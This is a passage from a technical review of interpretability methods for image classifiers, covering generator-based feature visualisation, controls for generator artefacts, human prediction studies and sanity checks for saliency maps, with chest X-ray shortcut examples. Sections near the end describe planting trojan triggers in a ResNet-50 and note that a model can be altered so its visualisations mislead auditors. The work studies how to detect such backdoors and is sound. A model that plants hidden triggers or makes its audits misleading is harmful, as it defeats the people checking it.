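In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why some of DGN-AM's pictures lacked a clear object. The pictures for "school bus", for example, did not show a whole bus in a typical position. Either the method was flawed or the unit had learned from photographs that rarely showed a whole bus in that position.

They took five such classes: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. From each class, they moved the photographs that show a typical, complete view (which they call canonical) into a new class. They brought each class up to about 1,300 images with augmentation, which makes altered copies of photographs. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

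For the new canonical classes, DGN-AM drew a whole bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet and a tabby facing forward. Its pictures for the remaining photographs looked much like the earlier, incomplete ones. So the generator could already draw a whole bus, and the structure missing from the earlier pictures reflected the training photographs.

Canonical photographs made up only 2% of the original school bus class, 3% of the tabby class, 4% of the terrier class, 6% of the hartebeest class and 18% of the cup class. The share was mostly higher in classes for which DGN-AM had drawn clear objects, such as table lamps (31%) and bramblings, a type of finch (49%). But the share can't be the only factor, because DGN-AM also drew clear joysticks, and that class had a share of 19%, hardly more than the cup class.

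Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method represents the units well, but it also shows that the method can miss features found in only some of the photographs. About 26 of the original school bus photographs showed a typical whole bus, but the pictures generated for that unit did not. The whole bus appeared only when those photographs had their own class. If 2% of a hospital's positive X-rays contain a mark that the classifier has learned to use, the pictures for the positive class may also omit it, and nobody would know to put those X-rays in a separate class.

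### How a prior can hide a failure

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the problem with a simple objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(\log P_c(x) + \log p(x)\big)$$

As before, $P_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $p(x)$ is the prior. If the prior is nearly flat, the classifier determines the result. If the prior has a few sharp peaks because its model fitted the training images too closely (overfitted), the result is close to one of those peaks whatever the classifier has learned.

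An invented example with a single number shows how this can hide a failure. Let $x$ be the brightness of a marker in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose the log-probability of disease is $-(x-m)^2/2$, so the classifier is most confident when the brightness is $m$. The prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of $v$. The search then maximises

$$-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2} - \frac{(x-1)^2}{2v},$$

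and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x^* = \frac{vm + 1}{v + 1}.$$

Classifier A has $m = 2$ and classifier B has $m = 6$, so an unusually bright marker makes B confident of disease. With a broad prior, $v = 9$, the search returns 1.9 for A and 5.5 for B, and the problem with B is obvious. With a narrow prior, $v = 0.04$, it returns 1.04 and 1.19, and the two pictures look almost the same.

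Even an accurate prior can do this. If real markers have a variance of 0.25, a prior with that variance still gives 1.2 and 2.0. This may be harmless at the original hospital, where no marker has a brightness of 6. At a hospital with brighter markers, classifier B could produce many false alarms that the picture gave no reason to expect.

Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend different priors for different purposes. To check a model for failures, they advise against an overfitted prior and suggest that a slightly weak one that merely favours natural colours may be enough. To learn about a category that the model already recognises correctly, they advise against a weak prior, because the search may return something far from any real image. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) repeat this advice for medical AI in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*. The advice is hard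 to apply in studies such as Lang and colleagues', which use the same pictures to look for both new signs of disease and confounders.

The argument is theoretical, and Montavon and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing of four possible priors. They also made pictures for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using a simple penalty, a learned model of image probability or a generator as the prior. The network classified all the pictures with full certainty, but only those made with the two learned priors were sharp and realistic. The classifier's confidence therefore did not show how much the prior had contributed.

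### MACO: fixing the frequencies

One way to limit the generator's influence is to do without a generator. MACO, short for magnitude-constrained optimisation, is the Fourier search mentioned earlier that changes only the phases of the waves. The image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(x')\rvert,$$

where $r$ holds the magnitudes (strengths) of the waves, $\varphi$ their phases, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ is the average over a set of natural images. Fel and colleagues compute $r$ only once.

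They chose this constraint after finding that an ordinary Fourier search on a vision transformer produced far more fine detail than photographs contain. Experiments had also shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. With the magnitudes fixed, the search needs only two random transformations, cropping and noise, instead of about ten.

This prior's average magnitudes describe only how much coarse and fine detail photographs contain, not what a dog, a lung or a tube looks like. So if a tube appears next to a lesion in a MACO picture, the prior can't have added it to complete the scene. However, a unit that responds to fine mesh may need far more fine detail than an average photograph has, and MACO can't supply it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature.

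The MACO paper compared MACO with the older Fourier search and a search over pixels on three networks, using 500 pictures for each. It left out methods with learned priors, which would score better on realism because of the prior alone. MACO's pictures were closest to real photographs on every network, but its FID advantage was small, for example 231 against 250 for the Fourier search on one of the transformers.

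They also showed the pictures to six other classifiers. These recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of the Fourier pictures. This shows that the pictures are recognisable, but it is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because if one network relies on a peculiar shortcut, other networks may well fail to recognise a faithful picture of that shortcut.

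In a study, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which copy activated the unit more. Those who had seen MACO's pictures were correct more often than those who had seen the older Fourier pictures. The older pictures did not help significantly compared with no pictures. All the units were class scores, though, so a picture that revealed the class could have been enough. A participant who recognises a shark can choose the copy in which the shark is visible without knowing which part of the shark the network uses.

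### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL makes an image whose activations in the network's intermediate layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises an activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of that class, and for a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations from all positions in the image and compares them with the sorted activations of the references. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes and covers four positions. In the references, the sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 5, because the eyes are in one place. A picture full of eyes might have activations of 4, 5, 5 and 6. The average squared difference is

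$$\frac{(4-0)^2 + (5-0)^2 + (5-1)^2 + (6-5)^2}{4} = 14.5.$$

The search keeps one strong response and weakens the others, which discourages the repeated fragments that appear in many feature visualisations. Because sorting discards the positions, features such as eyes could still be in the wrong place, and Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Matching activations alone would also reproduce everything else in the reference images. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit under study. They compute this estimate with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the saliency methods mentioned earlier. This reduces the influence of the background in the ear unit example, but any errors in LRP carry over to VITAL.

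The basic version for class units doesn't use these relevance estimates, and its loss doesn't include the class score. Suppose two classifiers are identical except in the last layer, where one uses chest tubes and the other ignores them. Given the same reference X-rays, the basic version would produce the same picture for both. The picture shows what the intermediate layers detect in images of the class, which may include features the class unit doesn't use. Görgün and colleagues also describe a version for class units that uses relevance estimates, which would not have this limitation.

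They tested VITAL on five networks. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Images | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with activation statistics. The accuracy in the first column is a useful check because the network should at least assign a picture to the class it is meant to explain. MACO did surprisingly badly here, given that other networks recognised most of its pictures in Fel and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different version of ResNet50 and larger images, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. They do at least show that MACO's performance depends heavily on how one runs it.

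The FID values favour VITAL almost by design, because they are computed from activations near the end of ResNet50, where VITAL also matches activations. The CLIP results are more independent of VITAL's method. On one of the transformers, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures but only 64.8% of real photographs. A picture that is easier to recognise than a photograph is probably a tidied-up example of the class, which helps with naming a unit but not with discovering its peculiarities.

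In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of the other methods, both for matching a class name and for matching photographs that activated a hidden unit. The participants also described class pictures in their own words, without seeing the class name. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. Like the medical ratings discussed earlier, these results are not evidence that the pictures are faithful.

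Görgün and colleagues suggest using diffusion models to make VITAL's pictures photorealistic, but warn that artefacts from such a model could make the pictures less faithful to the network.

### Pasting in one change at a time

Researchers who use a generator can test each of its additions separately. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives an X-ray a disease score of 0.20. A generator edits the X-ray, adding a lesion and a chest tube, and the score rises to 0.90. The researchers cut the lesion out of the edited image, paste it into the original at the same position and run the classifier again. They then do the same with the tube.

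| Image | Score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | – |
| Full edit | 0.90 | +3.58 |
| Original with only the lesion | 0.88 | +3.38 |
| Original with only the tube | 0.21 | +0.06 |

The lesion accounts for nearly all of the change and the tube for almost none, so in this picture the tube is the generator's addition. Log-odds suit this comparison better than scores, because a score already near 1 has little room to rise. The two separate changes add up to 3.44. The remaining 0.14 comes from small changes elsewhere in the image or from the lesion and tube acting together.

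The reverse test is also useful. It starts with the full edit and restores the original pixels where the tube is. If the score falls only to 0.89, the tube matters little even when the lesion is present. Testing each part alone can be misleading if the classifier responds to a combination. If the lesion alone had scored 0.25, the tube alone 0.21, and both together 0.90, neither part would have looked important in separate tests, although the classifier needed both.

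Pasting can leave a visible seam, and the classifier may respond to it. To check this, we can cut the same region from the generator's unedited copy of the X-ray and paste it into the original. The score should stay at 0.20. If it changes, the seam or an inversion error is affecting the result.

The result also applies only to this X-ray and this drawing of a tube. The classifier may respond to tubes that look different or lie elsewhere in the chest, so one would have to repeat the test on many X-rays. Some changes also have no outline to cut along. A change in exposure affects every pixel, but one can adjust the brightness of the original directly. A larger heart displaces the lung next to it, and there may be no way to separate that change from its surroundings.

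Pasting leaves most of the image as a real photograph, which reduces the risk that the classifier reacts to some general peculiarity of synthetic images. A separate check is needed to show whether the classifier processes synthetic images along the same internal path as real ones.

### Changing the generator or the classifier

Another control is to keep the classifier and repeat the edit with a different generator. If the tube disappears but the lesion and the high score remain, the tube probably came from the first generator.

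*Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that CycleGANs retrained with identical settings gave tumours a noticeably different appearance. An explanation based on a single training run may therefore describe something that arose by chance in that run.

Agreement between two generators is less informative if they learned from the same images, since both may have learned that lesions and tubes go together. A better second generator would learn from images of patients in whom lesions and tubes are unrelated, such as outpatients who have lesions but no tubes. Cohen and colleagues' 33 models show how strongly the mix of training images can affect the result.

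The opposite control replaces the classifier and keeps the generator, the starting image and the settings the same. Any change that still appears does not depend on what the original classifier learned. The replacement can be a network with random weights, but this is a weak test when the classifier alone guides the search. A random network's gradients may be too noisy to produce a meaningful change, so an unchanged image would not prove that the original explanation was faithful. A random network is a stronger test when the method has another source of guidance, such as the robust classifier in DVCE.

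A more demanding replacement is a classifier trained on the same X-rays with the tubes covered up. It can still learn to recognise lesions, but nothing in its training teaches it to respond to tubes. If the generator adds a tube for this classifier as often as for the original one, the tubes in the original pictures are not evidence of a shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues' test with altered photographs follows the same logic, using one generator to compare units with known differences in training. In methods such as StylEx and progressive exaggeration, the classifier helps train the generator, so the generator has to be retrained with the replacement. Otherwise it may still reproduce what it learned from the original classifier.

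## Tests of whether feature visualisations describe the classifier

The controls described above can show that a chest tube in a picture came from the generator. But a picture can be a poor guide to how a classifier treats ordinary photographs even when no generator has added anything to it. Researchers have tested feature visualisations for this problem by comparing the activations that synthetic and real images cause inside a network, by checking whether the pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour, and by planting features in a classifier to see which methods reveal them. Most of these tests date from 2020 to 2024 and used pictures made with hand-written priors, but some of the planted-feature tests included generators.

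### Activations inside the network

If a picture shows what a classifier looks for in a cat, it should produce much the same activations in the layers leading to the "cat" score as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet with pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method, which does not use a learned generator. They tested the units that give the class scores because it is clear what those units should respond to.

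For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the same parts of the layer are most active for both. They did this for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. If we call the average correlations $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$, their similarity score is

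$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The rescaling is useful because even unrelated photographs share edges and colours, so their correlation may not be zero. A score of 1 means the cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs from other classes do. For example, if the correlation were 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes and 0.32 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

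The scores stayed close to zero through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. A mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat with unusual edges or colours. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good visualisation should match photographs in the middle and upper layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex content. The rise in the last third is weak evidence that the pictures are faithful, because the search raises the class score and so makes the last layers respond as they would to a cat, however the earlier layers respond.

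Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That may be too strong, because a faithful picture can also score low. Photographs of cats often share sofas and carpets as well as fur and ears. A picture that isolates what drives the "cat" unit should leave out the sofas, and this alone would lower its score. Weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class score, as Görgün and colleagues do when they make pictures of hidden units, could reduce the problem.

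A high score would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues compare their check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't establish that the patient is healthy. A randomly chosen photograph of a cat scores 1 on average, by the definition of the scale, but it doesn't show which parts of the cat the classifier uses. A generator that drew perfectly realistic cats would pass for the same reason, even if the classifier had contributed only the choice of class. VITAL has a related advantage because it matches activations at some layers, so a fair test of it would use only the other layers.

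Geirhos and colleagues circulated their findings in 2023. Later that year, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, disputed that the problem affects feature visualisation in general. They compared the network's activations for their synthetic images with those for natural images, and report that the synthetic images follow natural paths through the network. Their method searches over pixels, with light penalties on fine detail and random geometric transformations. They keep the prior weak so that it adds as little as possible to the images.

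Neither of these studies tested pictures made with a learned generator. The score for such pictures would be more informative if it were compared with the score from a control, such as the replacement classifier described earlier. If pictures guided by a classifier that never learned to recognise cats scored as high as pictures guided by the real one, the high score would reflect only the generator's realism.

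### Choosing between two photographs

A more practical test is whether people who have seen the pictures can predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants had to choose which of two photographs more strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). One photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. Participants also saw reference images for the unit, which were either synthetic pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method or real photographs. In the main version, nine reference images activated the unit strongly and nine weakly.

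| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong, nine weak (repeat) | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

Participants without reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the synthetic pictures helped, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

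Experts did no better than lay people. Units chosen for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random units, and the difference was not significant. The attractive visualisations in publications may therefore be no more useful for prediction than other visualisations.

The reference photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. But participants can succeed without knowing what causes the activation. Suppose a unit responds to branches, and all the reference photographs show a bird on a branch. A participant who thinks the unit detects birds will still choose a photograph of a bird on a branch over one of a car. The task therefore doesn't test whether synthetic pictures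 separate the cause from things that merely accompany it, as their supporters claim.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, it was where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who thought that a unit that detected branches was detecting birds would tend to choose wrongly.

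The experiment had five conditions with 50 online participants each. Four groups saw nine reference images, which were synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those given synthetic ones. The other three groups with reference images scored almost the same as this second group, and the differences among the four were not significant.

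Two simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well, each scoring 63%. One picks the copy in which the main object remains visible, and the other picks the copy whose square covers the less varied part of the photograph. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two researchers who designed the task scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

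These results are evidence against the claim that synthetic pictures isolate causes better than photographs, at least in a form that people can use. But the test is coarse, because a large square may cover both the bird and the branch. Participants also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The MACO study described earlier used a similar task, but only for class scores.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

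*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same choice between two photographs in a much larger study, covering 767 units in nine networks. Over 1,900 online participants gave more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when the reference images were photographs, and did worse for every network when the reference images were synthetic.

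Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. Units in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs in the study, were harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest. Part of the decline with synthetic pictures may be due to the search that generates them, because researchers had developed most of its settings on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the penalty that keeps the pictures varied, but they could not redesign the whole procedure for each network.

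Synthetic pictures from a ResNet-50 trained to be adversarially robust were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary one. This agrees with DVCE's results for robust classifiers. Even for the robust network, photographs were more helpful than the synthetic pictures.

All these results came from photographs at the very ends of a unit's range. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from around the 99th percentile of activation. Participants' accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic. It also fell sharply, though not as far, when they were photographs.

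Participants had probably learned to recognise extreme cases and little else about the units. The test could be unfair if the photographs that activated a unit most strongly formed a separate group, for example if the unit responded very strongly to cat faces and moderately to cars. This is unlikely, because the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top.

The same tasks would work for pictures made with a generator, since only the reference images would have to change. The task that covers part of the photograph would be the better choice, because realistic pictures might do well in the other task just by resembling the photographs that participants have to judge, including their backgrounds.

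### Planting a trigger

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew for certain what the units responded to. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) removed this uncertainty in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting "trojans" in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image.

They altered a small share of the ImageNet photographs and continued training the network on the result. There were four triggers of each of three types:

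- **Patches.** They pasted a small image, such as a smiley face, into 1 photograph in 3,000 and changed the label, in this case to "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** They redrew whole photographs in a style such as jaguar spots or wood grain and changed the labels.
- **Natural features.** They relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, so that the network learned to associate forks with the class "cicada". This affected about 1 photograph in 1,500 for each trigger.

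The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles produced the wrong answer at least 82% of the time, while the natural features did so 31% to 43% of the time. The natural features are most like the confounders in medical data, because they are part of the scene.

Casper and colleagues then applied nine methods that create or assemble images to raise the score of the affected class. They produced 100 images per trigger with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method, and no method reliably revealed the styles.

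Two of the most successful methods used a generator to create "robust feature-level adversaries", patches that make the network give the chosen answer when pasted into many different photographs. One method searches for a suitable change to the numbers inside the generator, and the other retrains the generator to produce many such patches. Ordinary Fourier visualisations were among the worst methods, but visualising the class score was one of the best when the image was represented by a small network that computes each pixel's colour. Visualising the hidden units that most affected the class worked less well than visualising the class score itself.

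These results show that a learned prior doesn't necessarily hide a planted feature. But Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise, and a generator for natural images can probably draw many of them. A faint scanner mark would be a harder test. Casper and colleagues also caution that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real shortcuts may be harder to find.

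A generated patch that looks like an object may fool the network because of a pattern people don't notice, rather than because of the object. Casper and colleagues therefore also developed SNAFUE, which uses pieces of real photographs instead of generated patches. It looks for pieces that cause activations similar to those from the generated patches, pastes them into other photographs and keeps those that change the network's classification. SNAFUE was also among the best methods.

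### The 2024 competition

Casper then organised a contest based on the same network, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 published triggers. They could also try to identify four secret natural-feature triggers by any method, this time without a list of options. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

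| Entry | How it represents the trigger | Secret triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained GAN | 4 | None |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 | None |
| FEUD | Patches refined by a diffusion model | 3 | Basket for carrot |
| Prototype Generation | Images from a pixel search | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Pieces of real photographs | 1 | Barrel for carrot, white dog for chair, boxing gloves for potted plant |

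RFLA-Gen2, a new version of the method that retrains the generator, also set a record on the published triggers. Its training rewards patches that produce the wrong output and penalises patches that look like the target class. Without this penalty, drawing a drum might be the easiest way to make the network output "drum".

The two entries that found all four secret triggers also both compare the altered network with an ordinary one. RFLA-Gen2 takes into account how the two networks' predictions differ. TextCAVs estimates how sensitive each class is to many different words and looks for words that matter more in the altered network. This comparison helps greatly in removing everything that an ImageNet classifier normally associates with drums. But a hospital that suspects a shortcut in its classifier doesn't have an otherwise identical classifier without the shortcut. The closest substitute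 may be a classifier trained on another hospital's images, which would also differ in other ways.

FEUD searches for a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer, uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and gives both the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which draws a clearer picture. The organisers judged its pictures the most realistic. Yet its guess for the carrot was a basket, and a mistake in the description can easily lead to a convincing picture of the wrong object.

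Prototype Generation, by contrast, uses very weak priors, which the organisers think may help it show uncommon features. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to produce pictures of the class's ordinary features and obscure the trigger, so they changed the objective for the competition. Ordinary features still dominated many of their pictures.

With only four secret triggers, the difference between three and four correct guesses is weak evidence of which method is better. The entrants also had an advantage over real auditors because they knew there was something to find.

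### What the extremes leave open

A search for the image that most activates a unit finds only the unit's maximum, which does not determine how the unit responds to other images. Borowski and colleagues had warned that such a search could miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument precise with a theorem.

Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$, and suppose we have a perfect visualisation method. It returns the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer now has to predict the activation for other images. Guessing $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$ every time is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that $f$ is a neural network. For any rule $D$ that turns the visualisation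 into predictions, and for any $f$, there is another network $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for much simpler functions, including convex ones, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. To see why convexity doesn't help, let $x$ be the size of the heart in an X-ray, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and take two units with activations

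$$f(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad g(x) = x^8.$$

Both functions are convex, with a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. The visualisations are therefore identical and show the largest possible heart. But for a heart of size 0.8, the first unit has an activation of 0.8 and the second only 0.17. A viewer can't tell from the visualisation whether this heart's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

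Weighted sums are simpler still, and they can hide a shortcut. Let $a$ be the visibility of a lesion and $b$ the visibility of a chest tube, both between 0 and 1, and compare the scores of two classifiers:

$$f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b \quad\text{and}\quad g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

Both scores are highest when the lesion and the tube are fully visible, so both pictures show a lesion and a tube. For an X-ray with a tube and no lesion, the first classifier gives a score of 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. The second classifier's picture is correct, because no generator has added anything and the search has found the true maximum, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies mainly on the tube.

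The extremes are enough to work out the activation for a new image only in a few cases, such as a weighted sum with a single input. If we know that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, we can tell which extreme a new image's activation is closer to, but not its exact value.

The theorem describes a worst case. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like the misleading $f'$. It also measures the error on whichever possible image makes it largest, and that image may be static that no camera would produce. Borowski and colleagues' participants got far more than half of the answers right with synthetic pictures, but the near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that the problem is not purely theoretical.

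Researchers can also show viewers samples at many activation levels, like those from EnergyDPS, which give more information than a single maximum. In the first example, one sample with a heart of size 0.8, shown with its activation, would distinguish $f$ from $g$. In the second, a picture of a tube without a lesion would do so, but only if the generator can draw a tube without also drawing a lesion. A limited number of samples still doesn't determine the activation for other images, especially those with features that appear in none of the samples.

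Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while barely changing its answers for ordinary photographs. They recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods. In the lesion and tube example, the picture gives good reason to suspect that the classifier is responding to the tube. Running the classifier on real X-rays that contain a tube but no lesion would test that suspicion.

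## Tests of saliency maps and their comparison with generated images

Saliency maps can also look convincing but describe a classifier badly. Researchers have tested them by scrambling the classifier's weights, deleting the pixels the maps highlight, comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines, and planting confounders. Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers could also apply several of them to counterfactual images.

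### How the maps are computed

The gradient map introduced at the start shows only the effect of a very small change in each pixel, so it can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel, and $x = 3$. The derivative is zero, so the map leaves the pixel blank, although turning the pixel black would lower the score from 1 to 0.

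Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the derivative along the path from a black baseline to the actual image. The derivative is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the total change in brightness, 3, gives 1, which is the whole score.

Grad-CAM uses the activations in the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average derivative of the class score with respect to that channel's activations, and adds up the weighted channels:

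$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose one channel responds to lesions and has a weight of 2, and another responds to ribs and has a weight of −1. A position with activations of 3 and 1 gets a value of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position with activations of 0 and 4 gets 2 × 0 − 1 × 4 = −4, which the formula replaces with zero. The last layer often has only one position for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is coarse.

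### Scrambling the classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no information from any classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They therefore proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

One test randomises the classifier's weights in stages, from the output layer down until the whole network is random, and computes a new map at each stage. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. In the experiments, these networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a map depends on what the classifier has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

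Adebayo and colleagues used a large ImageNet network and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. These are the results of randomising the weights:

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the score for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of last-layer activations | Map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
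| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, shapes remained |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient multiplied by the pixel's change from the baseline | Signs changed, shapes remained |

The last two methods kept the shapes because they multiply by the image. Suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have values (0, 0, 1, 1), where zero is the black background. If the trained network's gradient is (3, −2, 1, −1), the product is (0, 0, 1, −1). If the random network's gradient is (−1, 4, −2, 1), the product is (0, 0, −2, 1). The signs have reversed, but both maps are nonzero only at the two pixels that belong to the digit, so someone who looks only at the size of the values will see a digit in both.

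With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change visibly, but they still marked parts of the digit that a viewer would find plausible.

### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures came from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network's map may mark it too. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, since many show one centred object.

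They therefore built tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

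This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But on ordinary images, its maps may still look the same for a good classifier and a useless one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a classifier with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they think the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many methods that pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found two further problems. One is in the measure of similarity. The test often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. It is a product of two factors, one of which is

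$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.1$, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.52. Two unrelated patches of static have a covariance of about zero and get 0.05. Since a low similarity counts as success, a method that drew new static every time would do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble static, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

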